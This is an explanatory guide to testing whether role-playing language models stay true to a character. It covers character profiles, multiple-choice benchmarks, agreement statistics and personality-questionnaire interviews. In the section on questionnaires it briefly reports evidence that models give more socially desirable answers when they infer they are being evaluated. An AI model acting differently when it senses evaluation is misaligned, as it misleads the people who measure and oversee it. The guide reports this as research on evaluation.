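# How to test whether a role-playing language model stays true to its character

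## What fidelity to a character means and what it can be checked against

A role-playing model is a language model (a program that generates text) instructed or trained to speak and act as a specified character. The character may come from a novel or a history book, be a living person, or exist only in a few lines that a user typed. People use these models for company, as characters in video games, as practice partners in training courses and as digital stand-ins for themselves. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a count from May 2025 of over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters on the service Character.AI.

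The developer or user describes the character in a character profile, a text that sets out facts, personality, manner of speech, relationships and limits of knowledge. Fidelity is how closely the model's words and choices match what that character would say and choose. This is difficult to judge because a character in a novel never heard the user's question, so an evaluator usually has to infer how the character would respond.

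Dorcas Wray, an invented character, has a profile of five lines:

- **Facts:** Dorcas Wray, 61, keeps a canal lock at Thornley in the north of England. The year is 1887. She took the post in 1871, when her husband drowned in the lock.
- **Personality:** Dutiful, wary of strangers, hard to hurry. She keeps the canal company's rules, including the one that shuts the lock at dusk, even when they cost her.
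- **Manner of speech:** Short, dry sentences. No endearments, no compliments.
- **Relationships:** Her brother Amos, a boatman, owes her four pounds. They have not spoken for two years.
- **Limits of knowledge:** She has never been more than twenty miles from Thornley and knows nothing that a villager of 1887 could not know.

### The parts of fidelity

Suppose a boatman knocks after dark and asks Dorcas to open the lock because his daughter has a fever. A model playing her replies, "Oh, my darling, of course I'll open up! Rules can sleep when a little one is poorly. What she needs is penicillin and a cuddle, and I can promise you one of them tonight."

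Many users would enjoy that reply. The English is faultless and the joke works, but almost nothing in it fits Dorcas. She does not call strangers darling, and she would not drop the company's rule in half a sentence. She also could not know about penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928. The reply therefore gets her manner of speech, her personality, her decision and the limits of her knowledge wrong. It makes no errors about the plain facts or her relationship with Amos, but only because it never mentions them.

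*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides fidelity in much the same way, into linguistic style, knowledge, and personality together with thinking. It regards style and knowledge as the surface. According to the survey, the model should recall what the character knows and withhold what the character could not know. For example, a model playing Socrates should not write computer code, even though it can. Researchers call showing knowledge the character could not have "character hallucination". A rubric (a set of written scoring criteria) in *EvolvingWorld* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary farmer who understands advanced magical theory.

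Decisions deserve a place of their own beside personality, since a model can describe Dorcas as dutiful when asked and still open the gate.

People who try to recognise an acquaintance in a text chat attend to similar things. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had ten groups of three people who knew each other play a game in which one player impersonated another and the third had to tell them apart. In interviews afterwards, the players said they had relied on writing habits, personality traits and biographical facts. These answers overlap with the surveys partly because the researchers sorted them using existing categories of writing style and personality, though they did so after the players had given their own accounts.

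A test described as measuring fidelity may instead measure fluency, entertainment or user satisfaction, which are all different things. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) scores character consistency, entertainment value and language fluency separately, and the rubric in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) has separate items for knowledge limits, voice and engagement. Gusev notes that companies with many users can also track how many return and what ratings they leave, but the Dorcas with the penicillin joke would do better on those measures. Helpfulness can also reduce fidelity. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that plays the user's enemy less well as it becomes more helpful. A perfect Dorcas would give poor medical advice, so skill at a task is also separate from fidelity, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026)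 treats it that way.

When a scorer gives one overall mark, these qualities run together. The Kuaishou GameMind Lab, in *TRACE BENCH* (2026), calls this "criterion entanglement".

### Standards of comparison

The source text is the firmest standard for a fictional character because it supplies ground truth, an answer fixed independently of both the model and the scorer. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracted dialogues for 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books and held back the last tenth of each book's plots for testing. An evaluator can put the model into one of the held-back scenes and compare its lines with the original ones, which serve as the reference.

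Some references are not fully independent of language models. In *CoSER* the speech always comes from the book, but a language model inferred some of the thoughts and actions. Chen and colleagues report in *From Persona to Personalization* that the "ground truth" replies in such tests typically come from another language model, in which case the test measures resemblance to that model. Characters also change over the course of a story. *ArcANE* (2026) therefore ties each reference to a phase of the novel and cuts off the context at the matching chapter, so that a model cannot pass a test set early in the story by playing the character as they are at the end.

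Human labels are a looser standard. *InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) took personality labels for 32 characters from the Personality Database, a website where people vote on what characters are like, and added ratings from invited annotators who knew the characters. A character is labelled extroverted if more than 60 per cent of voters choose that label, introverted if fewer than 40 per cent do, and marginal otherwise. The accuracy score ignores marginal labels. Labels of this kind cover characters whose dialogue nobody has extracted, but a label such as "introverted" gives very little information and doesn't settle what a character would say in a particular scene.

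Where neither exists, the evaluator has only the profile. Scoring a reply from the profile and the conversation, without a real reply for comparison, is called reference-free scoring. It works for any character, but a profile is short and leaves most things open. If Dorcas says there is a doctor two miles up the towpath, she has added something that isn't in her five-line profile. A sensible reader would allow this, but it might fail under a rubric that confines her strictly to the profile.

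The wording of the profile also affects the score. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) prompted a general-purpose language model to act as a judge and score the same replies twice, each time with a different description of the character. One role-playing system had worked from the plainer description. Its character score on long dialogues rose by 0.92 when the judge was given that description too, while the scores of three other systems changed by at most 0.15. Since the replies were the same both times, the gain reflects the wording that the system and the judge shared, not a more faithful portrayal of the character.

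A living person offers more to check against than any book, because the person can answer new questions. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with a volunteer who contributed 72,652 private messages spanning about ten years. The volunteer's own answers to the test questions served as ground truth. The volunteer's friends were a further standard, since they know things about the person that no archive records. Wellyanto and colleagues write that "a model can match a population while missing the person." Comparing the model with a particular person catches this failure, which a check for general plausibility would miss.

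Dorcas has no such archive and no friends. Nobody ever wrote down her answer to the boatman, so there is no fact about what she said. A writer could write sample replies for her, but they would reflect one reading of her five lines, and another writer would read those lines differently.

Even a real reply is only one of many that would have been in character. Dorcas might say "Lock's shut till first light. Carry her to the doctor." She might ask whether the child is hot or only crying, and keep the gate closed while she waits for an answer. She might say nothing and point up the towpath. All three fit her profile, though they share hardly any words. Real people's replies can vary in the same way. Asked about big and small cities, Guo's volunteer answered "Big cities" and mentioned meeting all kinds of people; one of the imitations gave the same opinion in different words, mentioning opportunities.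 A reference reply is therefore good evidence of what the character is like, but a faithful reply need not match its wording. The hard cases are replies that sound right but have the character do the wrong thing, which *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) describes as plausible but behaviourally misaligned.

Early systems worked from a few sentences about a persona, as in the Persona-Chat dataset of 2018. Researchers scored them by word overlap with a reference, using measures such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences two texts share and runs from 0 to 1. Overlap works badly for open conversation. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports that BLEU scores against the original book dialogue are typically about 0.02, because valid performances differ so much in wording. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers turned to judges, which can accept a paraphrase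 and need no reference. Wang and colleagues objected in *CoSER* that judges have biases, for instance towards longer replies, and may not know the character, so they gave the judge the original conversation to read. *ACTOR* (2026) still uses their procedure, with a newer judge. Outside role-play, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that a reference helps a judge only modestly by itself, but clearly when the prompt explains how to use it. The return to references can only be partial, because characters like Dorcas have none.

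### The evaluator's three choices

*TRACE BENCH* sorts existing tests by how they elicit replies from the model and how they score them, and notes that the two can vary independently. An evaluator also needs a standard of comparison, which makes three decisions: how to elicit replies, what to compare them with, and who scores them.

A fixed question with fixed options takes little effort to run and repeat, but a model can know every fact about Dorcas and still be unable to keep up her voice. A single free reply shows the voice, but only briefly. A live conversation is closest to real use, but it may never touch the part of the profile being tested. Twenty turns about the weather, for example, give no evidence about Amos and the four pounds. If the rubric still requires a score for relationships, the scorer has to make one up, a problem that *TRACE BENCH* calls "evaluation blindness".

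The choice of scorer is largely a trade-off between the scorer's knowledge and the time and money that scoring takes. A program can count correct answers for almost no money, but it does so without understanding them. A friend of the person being imitated can judge with much more understanding, but has time for only a limited number of responses. The main methods combine the choices as follows.

| Method | How it elicits replies | What it compares them with | Who scores |
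|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Fixed question, fixed options | An answer key | A program |
| Personality interview | Fixed open questions | Human labels of the character | A language model that converts answers into trait scores |
| Judge without a reference | Single reply or conversation | The profile | A general-purpose language model |
| Reward model | Usually a single reply | Patterns learned from earlier ratings | A model trained on those ratings |
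| Scoring against a reference | Single reply or acted scene | The character's real words | Usually a judge that reads both |
| Profile checklist | Live conversation steered towards each item | Separate statements from the profile | A model that logs evidence for each item |
| Acquaintance test | Single replies or live chat | The person's own words | People who know the person |

### Reading the numbers

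Four statistics recur in this literature. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that match the key. If a model playing Dorcas gets 17 of 20 questions right, its accuracy is 85 per cent. With four options per question, guessing would average 25 per cent, so the useful range starts there.

Correlation measures whether an automatic scorer's marks rise and fall with those of human raters. Pearson correlation asks how nearly the two sets of marks lie on a straight line. Spearman correlation discards the marks, keeps only the order, and asks how well the two orders match. Both run from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect). Suppose human raters and three judges mark the same four replies:

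| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Pearson with humans | Spearman with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Judge C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Judge A never gives the same mark as the humans but still scores a perfect 1 on both measures, so a high correlation does not mean that the marks are right. Judge B has the order right but exaggerates the best reply, which lowers only the Pearson figure. Judge C swaps the order of two replies, which lowers both. Gusev chose Spearman because one version of *PingPong* used a ten-point scale and the other a five-point scale. A linear conversion between scales would leave Pearson unchanged too, but ranks also protect against scorers who stretch or bunch their marks unevenly.

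Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort items into categories, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters label ten of Dorcas's replies as faithful or unfaithful. Each calls five faithful, and they agree on eight of the ten. Agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each rater instead calls nine replies faithful and one unfaithful, but they choose different replies as unfaithful, they still agree on eight of the ten. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to −0.11 because the raters agree that most replies are faithful but not on which one is unfaithful.

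Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. In a hospital study, *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, raters agreed 97 per cent of the time on one item, but kappa was 0.027 (in a version of the statistic for more than two raters). A role-playing model that rarely slips will also produce lopsided labels, so raw agreement and kappa are best read together.

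The annotators in *InCharacter* were chosen for knowing the characters well, but they still disagreed fairly often about what the characters are like. Their kappa averaged 0.609 across 14 personality scales, on the border between what many papers call "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these bands, acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

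## Testing with multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests rely on questions whose answers the source has already fixed. The evaluator picks a fact, a decision or a motive, and usually ignores how the character would put it. For example, Dorcas could answer the boatman in many ways and stay in character, but her profile leaves little doubt about whether she would open the lock.

### Writing an item

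The evaluator writes the correct option and adds wrong ones that would tempt somebody who didn't know the character. A program shuffles the options, so that a model with a habit of answering C gains nothing by it, and works out the accuracy. Here is an item for Dorcas:

> An hour after dusk, a boatman knocks at Dorcas Wray's door. His daughter has a fever, the doctor lives two miles up the canal, and the boatman wants to take his boat through the lock. What does Dorcas do?
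>
> A. She opens the lock for him and reports it to the canal company in the morning.
>
> B. She lets him work the gates himself and goes back indoors.
>
> C. She keeps the lock shut and tells him to carry the girl along the towpath.
>
> D. She keeps the lock shut and sends a boy to ask her brother Amos to fetch the doctor.

The correct answer is C. In options A and B, she would break a company rule that she follows even when doing so puts her at a disadvantage. In option D, she would follow the rule but ask a favour of a brother she has not spoken to for two years.

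Many kind people would choose A, which makes it a good wrong option. In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write wrong options that would be plausible for an arbitrary person, so that general good sense would not be enough to find the right answer. Option D is weaker because a reader could argue that a child's fever is reason enough to end a family quarrel. If people who had read the profile split between C and D, the evaluator would have to rewrite the item. The evaluator also has to leave out some replies that are faithful to the character. Dorcas might keep the gate shut and ask whether the child is hot or only crying, but listing that beside C would give the question two right answers.

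The evaluator can read the model's choice from its probabilities or from its written reply. *RoleEval* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used both methods. For open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, it compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and took the highest. With this method, the model doesn't write anything in character. For closed models such as GPT-4, a program searched the reply for a letter.

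### Correcting for guesses

Lucky guesses inflate accuracy, but an evaluator can correct for them. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25, which gives *k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

When chance is 25 per cent, correcting an accuracy of 70 per cent for guessing gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, which means the model's score is 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect. The same accuracy gives only 0.40 on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50 per cent. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa.

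The correction assumes that a model guesses blindly, but models can often do better than chance without knowing the character. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling from Fictional Works* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents 445 questions, part of a dataset called CroSS, about why the main characters of 126 recent novels made particular decisions. In one, a literary agent named Nora decides not to continue a summer romance at long distance, and the model has to choose her reason from four options, including a fear that such relationships fail and a wish to concentrate on her own growth. The researchers noticed that common sense or sentence structure gave some answers away, so they replaced the wrong options with closer ones. Even then, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right motive 40.90 per cent of the time without a profile of the character.

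With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had summarised from the novel, accuracy rose to 57.75 per cent. After the usual correction, this is 44 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score. Measured from the 40.90 per cent that the model scored without a profile, it is only 29 per cent of the way. An evaluator can find this more realistic floor by running the test once without the profile.

The score a model can reach with little information about the character varies between tests. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the early part of the story before each decision, its accuracy for most characters was close to 25 per cent, which suggests that the options contained few clues to the right answer.

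### What the character knows

RoleEval tests plain knowledge of 300 celebrities and fictional characters. Its 6,000 questions are in both Chinese and English. For each character, 17 questions cover attributes, relationships and experiences, and three require the model to combine several facts, for example to work out which event came before Donald Trump's investment in a football team. Some questions contain a false premise. One is about why Leonardo da Vinci did not give his manuscripts to Francesco Melzi. In fact he did, and this is one of the answer options.

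In 2023, GPT-4 answered 76 per cent of the English questions about internationally known characters correctly, and the older GPT-3.5 answered 58 per cent. The gap is partly due to the test's design, because Shen and colleagues kept a character's questions only if GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on them by at least 15 percentage points. Training material also matters. Alibaba's Qwen-72B scored 66 per cent on Chinese questions about characters popular in China, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4's best result. Such questions are of little use for an invented character such as Dorcas, because a model given the profile can look up the answer.

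A character must also *not* know certain things, and in a novel those things change as the story goes on. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, and each question places the character at a particular moment in the story. First-year Harry Potter, for example, should not know whom he will marry. When asked whether they saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas, Hermione should know that she was absent, and Ron should know that he was there.

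TimeChara lets the model reply freely instead of choosing from options. Each question has a label stating what the character knows at that moment, and GPT-4 Turbo gives the reply 1 if it fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o scored 64.5 per cent overall. It scored 90 per cent on events the character had witnessed but only 46 per cent on future events, although it had been instructed not to mention them.

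The researchers then added a separate step in which the same model first worked out when the event happened and added a warning to the prompt if it was in the character's future. The score on future events rose to 94.5 per cent. GPT-4o could therefore withhold what the character could not know, but without this step it often failed to work out that it needed to.

### Decisions and motives

Xu and colleagues built the main test of decisions, LifeChoice, from 1,462 turning points in 388 novels. GPT-4 picked out the decisions from character analyses by literary experts on the study-guide website SuperSummary and wrote the options, and ten students removed poor questions. In one item, a court is about to condemn an innocent man it has mistaken for Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*. Valjean can stay silent, persuade the man to run, look for a legal loophole or reveal the truth in court,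 as he does in the novel. The researchers left out very popular books and replaced names with placeholders so that models would get less help from memorised plots.

GPT-4 scored 62.92 per cent in 2024 when it worked from an expert's description of the character and passages retrieved from the book. CharMap, a method that uses the description to find the episodes most relevant to the decision, raised this to 67.95 per cent. When the researchers also supplied the character's motive, accuracy reached 96.87 per cent, so most of the difficulty lies in working out the motive. Three students who read the full text up to the decision scored 92.01 per cent, but they covered only six novels with three to five characters each, so the figure is a rough guide to human performance.

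Scores have since risen to about the students' level. Wang and colleagues reported in *CoSER* that their own model, CoSER-70B, reached 93.47 per cent. It is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with further training on dialogue from novels, and the original Llama model already scored 86.48 per cent. In May 2026, *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* reported 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 60 per cent for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. LifeChoice can still separate weak models from strong ones, but the strongest models have little room left to improve on it.

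Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the questions are the same. GPT-3.5 scored at most 61.62 per cent in Xu and colleagues' experiments when it wasn't given the character's motive, but 78.07 per cent in *CoSER*, probably because the two teams gave it different background on the characters.

Questions about characters' motives are harder. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.07 per cent on the CroSS questions when given the reference profiles, which GPT-4 had compiled from the experts' analyses. Two human annotators given the same profiles averaged 72.58 per cent. In *CoSER*, GPT-4o and CoSER-70B both scored 64.49 per cent. The annotators missed more than a quarter of the answers. If they read carefully, either the profiles leave out information they needed or some of the answers marked correct are debatable.

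Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the profile one at a time. Accuracy fell by about nine points without the list of events, but by less than one without the description of personality. This suggests that CroSS mainly tests how well a model follows the plot, even though questions about motives seem to be about personality.

### Voice and social behaviour

Multiple-choice questions can also test a character's voice. The correct options in *SocialBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) are lines of dialogue that human checkers approved as in character. The wrong options are the same lines with a fact changed or rewritten in another tone. In one item, Pinocchio has to admit that he lied about sharing his cookies. He confesses in all four options, but the wording ranges from "I have misrepresented the facts" to "I goofed up".

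SocialBench has over 6,000 questions on 500 characters. Besides voice and knowledge, it tests whether a model can recognise emotions, remember earlier parts of a conversation and behave in character within a group. A program scores the memory questions by looking for keywords. In the group questions, a model playing an uncooperative character should choose the uncooperative option. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90 per cent with characters who behave positively towards a group and 75 per cent with those who behave negatively. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 87 and 52 per cent. Models trained to be helpful may find unhelpful characters harder to play, even in multiple-choice questions.

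Some models built for role-play did badly. Baichuan-NPC-Turbo averaged 51 per cent, while Baichuan's general-purpose model averaged 73. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on character dialogue, which had made such models worse at following instructions. A model can therefore score low because it has trouble with the exam format. The same problem may explain an odd result in *CoSER*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.07 per cent on LifeChoice but only 30.59 on CroSS, well below GPT-4 Turbo's score without a profile. SocialBench is still used, for instance in *CRPO* (2026), which describes a training method for role-playing models.

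*Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) presents RPEval, a benchmark designed so that a program can mark free replies. It gives the model a character description and a single message from another character. The model must then choose the character's emotion from a list of 13, answer yes or no to a practical or moral decision, or reply without revealing knowledge the character should not have. A program checks the last kind of reply for forbidden keywords.

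GPT-4o wrote the characters and scenarios. For emotions and decisions, anonymous volunteers answered as the character would, and their answers became the answer key. The researchers kept a yes-or-no scenario only if more than 70 per cent of the volunteers agreed. The final set has 9,018 scenarios, of which 241 test whether the model stays in character. What most volunteers expected is weaker evidence of how a character would behave than an event in a novel. The agreement rule also removes the scenarios on which people differ, and those may be the most difficult ones.

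| Model | Emotion | Decisions and morals | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.00% | 71.41% | 5.81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.11% | 73.86% | 59.75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.25% | 29.59% | 48.13% |

GPT-4o came close to Gemini on decisions but almost always broke character. For example, when it was playing a Russian monk in the year 1125 and the user asked who directed the film *Inception*, it named Christopher Nolan, though in language that suited a monk. The small Llama model stayed in character far more often than GPT-4o but did worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions. It may not have given a clear yes or no, or it may have favoured one answer regardless of the question.

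### Choosing and producing

Once the questions exist, these tests are cheap to run, and the scoring adds no noise. El Boudouri and colleagues ran RPEval six times on each model and found a standard deviation of about 0.89 percentage points in the average score. Ahn and colleagues needed a judge, and because of the expense they based their main comparison on 600 of their 10,895 questions. Even *TRACE BENCH*, which argues for testing in live conversation, describes fixed-answer tests as cheap, stable and free of judge noise.

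The main objection is that recognising the right behaviour is easier than producing it. A model could pick C for Dorcas and then, in conversation, call the boatman "my darling" and open the gate. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *CharacterBench* that multiple choice "overly simplifies the character-based dialogue task" and cannot fully test what a model generates. They accept that the format solves a real problem, since an ordinary reply may not show the trait being tested. They instead write questions that draw the trait out, then score the model's free reply. For example, the user asks a character from seventeenth-century England whether he is familiar with computers.

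One argument for multiple choice is that a fixed key makes the score checkable. A reader who doubts that Valjean goes to court can check the novel, but has no such source for checking a mark of 3 out of 5 for "character consistency". This is a good argument for fixed answers, but a test can have those without fixed *options*. TimeChara has free replies and a fixed label, and when Ahn and colleagues compared judges with human annotations on 300 replies, the judges were more accurate with the label than without it. Free replies do need a judge, though, which adds expense and errors.

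There is only indirect evidence of how large the gap is between choosing and producing. GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on RPEval's test of making decisions and 6 per cent on its test of hiding modern knowledge, but these are different skills, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the gap. *CoSER* offers a better comparison because six models both took LifeChoice and acted out scenes from books, and three human annotators rated their performances from 1 to 10.

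| Model | LifeChoice accuracy | Human rating of acted scenes |
|---|---|---|
| CoSER-70B | 93.47% | 6.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.07% | 6.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.07% | 3.12 |
| GPT-4o | 75.96% | 4.97 |
| CoSER-8B | 69.54% | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.10% | 3.60 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.66. Five of the models come in the same order on both measures. The exception is GPT-3.5, which ranks third at choosing and last at acting. With only six models, one exception changes the correlation a lot, so the figure is very uncertain. The human ratings also cover much more than decisions. GPT-3.5's characters may have done the right things and still been rated low because the prose was flat or unnatural.

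*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* provides a second comparison, between two ways of training the same small model. GRPO, a standard method, rewards the model with a numerical score, and DITTO adds written criticism of each attempt. The model trained with DITTO did better on LifeChoice, at 80 per cent against 69, but slightly worse when it acted out scenes from *CoSER*, at 51.2 against 54.1. The drop is small enough that chance could explain it, but the 11-point gain on LifeChoice came with no visible improvement in acting. The two measures do agree across wider differences in ability, with GPT-5.4 far ahead of GPT-5-nano on both.

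A high multiple-choice score is therefore some evidence that a model will play a character well, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar models will do it better. A more direct experiment would test the same model on the same decision, both as a multiple-choice question and as a scene. An evaluator could give a model the Dorcas item 20 times with the options shuffled, then have it play the scene with the boatman 20 times and record whether the lock opens. If the model chose C every time but opened the lock in half the scenes, the difference would measure the gap between its answers and its role-play for that decision, and the evaluator would not have to judge the quality of the prose.

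## Interviewing the character with personality questionnaires

Researchers have given role-playing models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality. In the simplest version, called self-report, the model picks the answer options itself. As with other multiple-choice tests, the model may pick an answer that it would contradict in conversation. In an interview, the character instead talks freely and a judge scores its answers.

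### How a psychological scale works

A psychological scale is a questionnaire with a fixed scoring rule. Its items are short statements, such as "Is talkative", and each helps to measure one trait, called a dimension. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common choice, the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items and five dimensions: openness (curiosity and a taste for new experiences), conscientiousness (order and reliability), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and sadness).

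People rate each item from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the score for a dimension is the average of its item ratings. Some items count against their dimension, so the scorer reverses them by subtracting the rating from 6. Suppose someone gives 2 to "Is curious about many different things", 2 to "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" and 5 to "Prefers work that is routine". The last item counts against openness, so its rating becomes 6 − 5 = 1. The openness score on these three items is (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.67, well below the midpoint of 3.

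Another popular scale, the 16Personalities test, has 60 items and four dimensions. The result is a four-letter type such as ISTJ, where I stands for introverted.

### One item, several routes

For a self-report, the evaluator asks a model playing Dorcas how well the statement "Prefers work that is routine" applies to her and tells it to reply with only a number. If the model replies "2", the reversed score is 4, which makes Dorcas fairly open to new experiences. That is odd for a woman who has kept the same lock for sixteen years and is hard to hurry. The number alone doesn't show whether the model misread the item, misjudged Dorcas or answered as its usual self.

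Wang and colleagues designed *InCharacter* to avoid this. A language model rewrites each item as a question, and a person checks the wording. The evaluator puts each question to the character in a fresh conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. Asked whether she prefers routine work, Dorcas might say, "Gates open at first light and shut at dusk. I've no complaint." A judge can then score this in three ways:

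- In plain option conversion, the judge decides how far Dorcas agrees with the original statement. It picks 5, and the scoring rule reverses this to 1.
- In dimension-specific conversion, the options name the trait instead of the level of agreement. The judge picks something like "1 (very closed to new experiences)".
- In whole-dimension rating, the judge reads a description of openness together with all of Dorcas's answers on that trait and gives a single score, perhaps 1.8. It can give more weight to a revealing answer than to a vague one.

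The evaluator then compares the result with a human label. Any score below the midpoint counts as low, so 1.8 is correct if people who know the character also consider her low in openness. Dorcas has no label. Several people could read her profile and supply one, but they would have little evidence about her openness, since the profile doesn't mention art, ideas or travel for pleasure.

### What *InCharacter* found

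Wang and colleagues tested 32 characters, including Hermione Granger, James Bond and Sheldon Cooper, on 14 scales. The scales cover general personality as well as things like empathy, attachment to partners and love of money. GPT-3.5 played the characters in the main experiments. The labels for the Big Five Inventory and 16Personalities came from the Personality Database votes. The labels for the other scales came from the invited annotators, who produced 93 sets of ratings, two or three for each character.

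The table gives the results with GPT-4 as the judge. "Per trait" is the share of individual labels that the model matched, and "whole character" is the share of characters for whom it matched every label.

| Method | Big Five, per trait | Big Five, whole character | 16Personalities, per trait | 16Personalities, whole character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 63.3% | 7.3% | 65.6% | 21.9% |
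| Self-report after written reasoning | 67.1% | 9.4% | 66.9% | 24.0% |
| Interview, plain conversion | 64.3% | 6.2% | 75.5% | 34.4% |
| Interview, dimension-specific conversion | 72.2% | 14.6% | 80.2% | 45.8% |
| Interview, whole-dimension rating | 76.6% | 31.2% | 80.7% | 44.8% |

The best interview clearly beat self-report on both scales. But on the Big Five, open questions gained only one percentage point when the judge used plain conversion, and the other 12 points came from better ways of reading the answers.

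A separate check of the judges helps to explain this. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 cases by hand for each scoring method. GPT-4 matched their labels exactly in 57 per cent of cases with plain conversion, 70 per cent with dimension-specific conversion and 82 per cent with whole-dimension rating. With half credit for scores exactly one point off, the figures rise to 71, 82 and 89 per cent. Plain conversion therefore misread more than four answers in ten, which may hide much of what the open questions bring out.

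Self-report gave more repeatable results. Over three runs, its Big Five scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 3.6 per cent for whole-dimension rating. But it also made the characters look more alike, with a standard deviation across characters of 0.71 points, compared with 1.03 in the interview. This is probably because the model's own habits pull every self-report in the same direction, so the answers are stable but not specific to the character.

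*The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence of one such habit in models, which give more socially desirable answers to Big Five questionnaires when they can infer that someone is evaluating them. This would especially distort the results for villains. Some characters in *InCharacter* refused to fill in the questionnaire because they were uncooperative. The researchers scored these refusals as neutral, so a reply that was in character counted as evidence of a middling personality.

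The interview has a similar weakness, since many of its "open" questions can be answered with a yes. The characters on Character.AI agreed with 65.8 per cent of the Big Five questions and disagreed with only 17.1 per cent. For example, Zhong Li, a calm and detached figure from the game *Genshin Impact*, said he often worried about worst-case scenarios. A scale mixes statements that count for and against a trait, so a model that agrees with everything tends to score near the middle. The Character.AI characters matched 52.2 per cent of the Big Five labels, about what guessing would achieve.

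Average scores also hide large differences between traits. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the models matched 94 per cent of the labels for agreeableness but only 59 per cent for extraversion and 57 per cent for neuroticism. On 16Personalities, the figure for extraversion was 72 per cent. How well a model appears to portray a trait therefore depends partly on the questionnaire and its labels.

### Later scores

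These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024. In *CoSER*, Wang and colleagues later ran the Big Five interview on nine models, which scored between 65 and 77 per cent per trait. GPT-4o scored highest, at 76.54 per cent. CoSER-70B and the much smaller CoSER-8B both scored 75.80 per cent, although human raters had thought the smaller model's acting much worse. On the stricter whole-character measure, the larger model got 11 of the 32 characters fully correct and the smaller one got seven.

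Human raters also scored the acting of six of these nine models. Across those six, the Spearman correlation between the per-trait score and the human rating is 0.58, slightly below the 0.66 for LifeChoice. Six models are too few to say which test better predicts human ratings.

The interview can also show how well a model extends a character beyond its source material. In *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) interviewed models playing 15 characters, mostly from Japanese comics and animation. The models answer by looking up passages in a long document about the character, but a personality questionnaire contains many questions that no passage covers. With GPT-4.1, ordinary lookup matched 65 per cent of the 16Personalities labels and 72 per cent of the Big Five labels. A method that looks for passages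 that let the model infer the character's attitudes raised these to 85 and 81.33 per cent. With only 15 characters, these gains are 12 more correct labels out of 60 and seven more out of 75.

### What a matching label proves

The labels reflect crowd opinion, which is less of a problem for a fictional character than for a living person, since a character has no private self that readers could be wrong about. If most people who know Sheldon Cooper call him introverted, that is good evidence of how the writers portrayed him. The evidence is weaker when voters disagree, which is a good reason for *InCharacter* to ignore marginal labels.

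The invited raters were only a partly independent check on the crowd. Wang and colleagues compared each rater's answers with the website's labels, asked for an explanation if one or two differed, and replaced raters with more than two differences. They also discussed the two main scales with the raters, which probably helps explain why agreement between raters was highest on those scales, with kappas of about 0.76 and 0.77 against an overall average of 0.609. Kappa was below 0.5 for vocational interests and attachment to partners, which stories seldom describe in detail.

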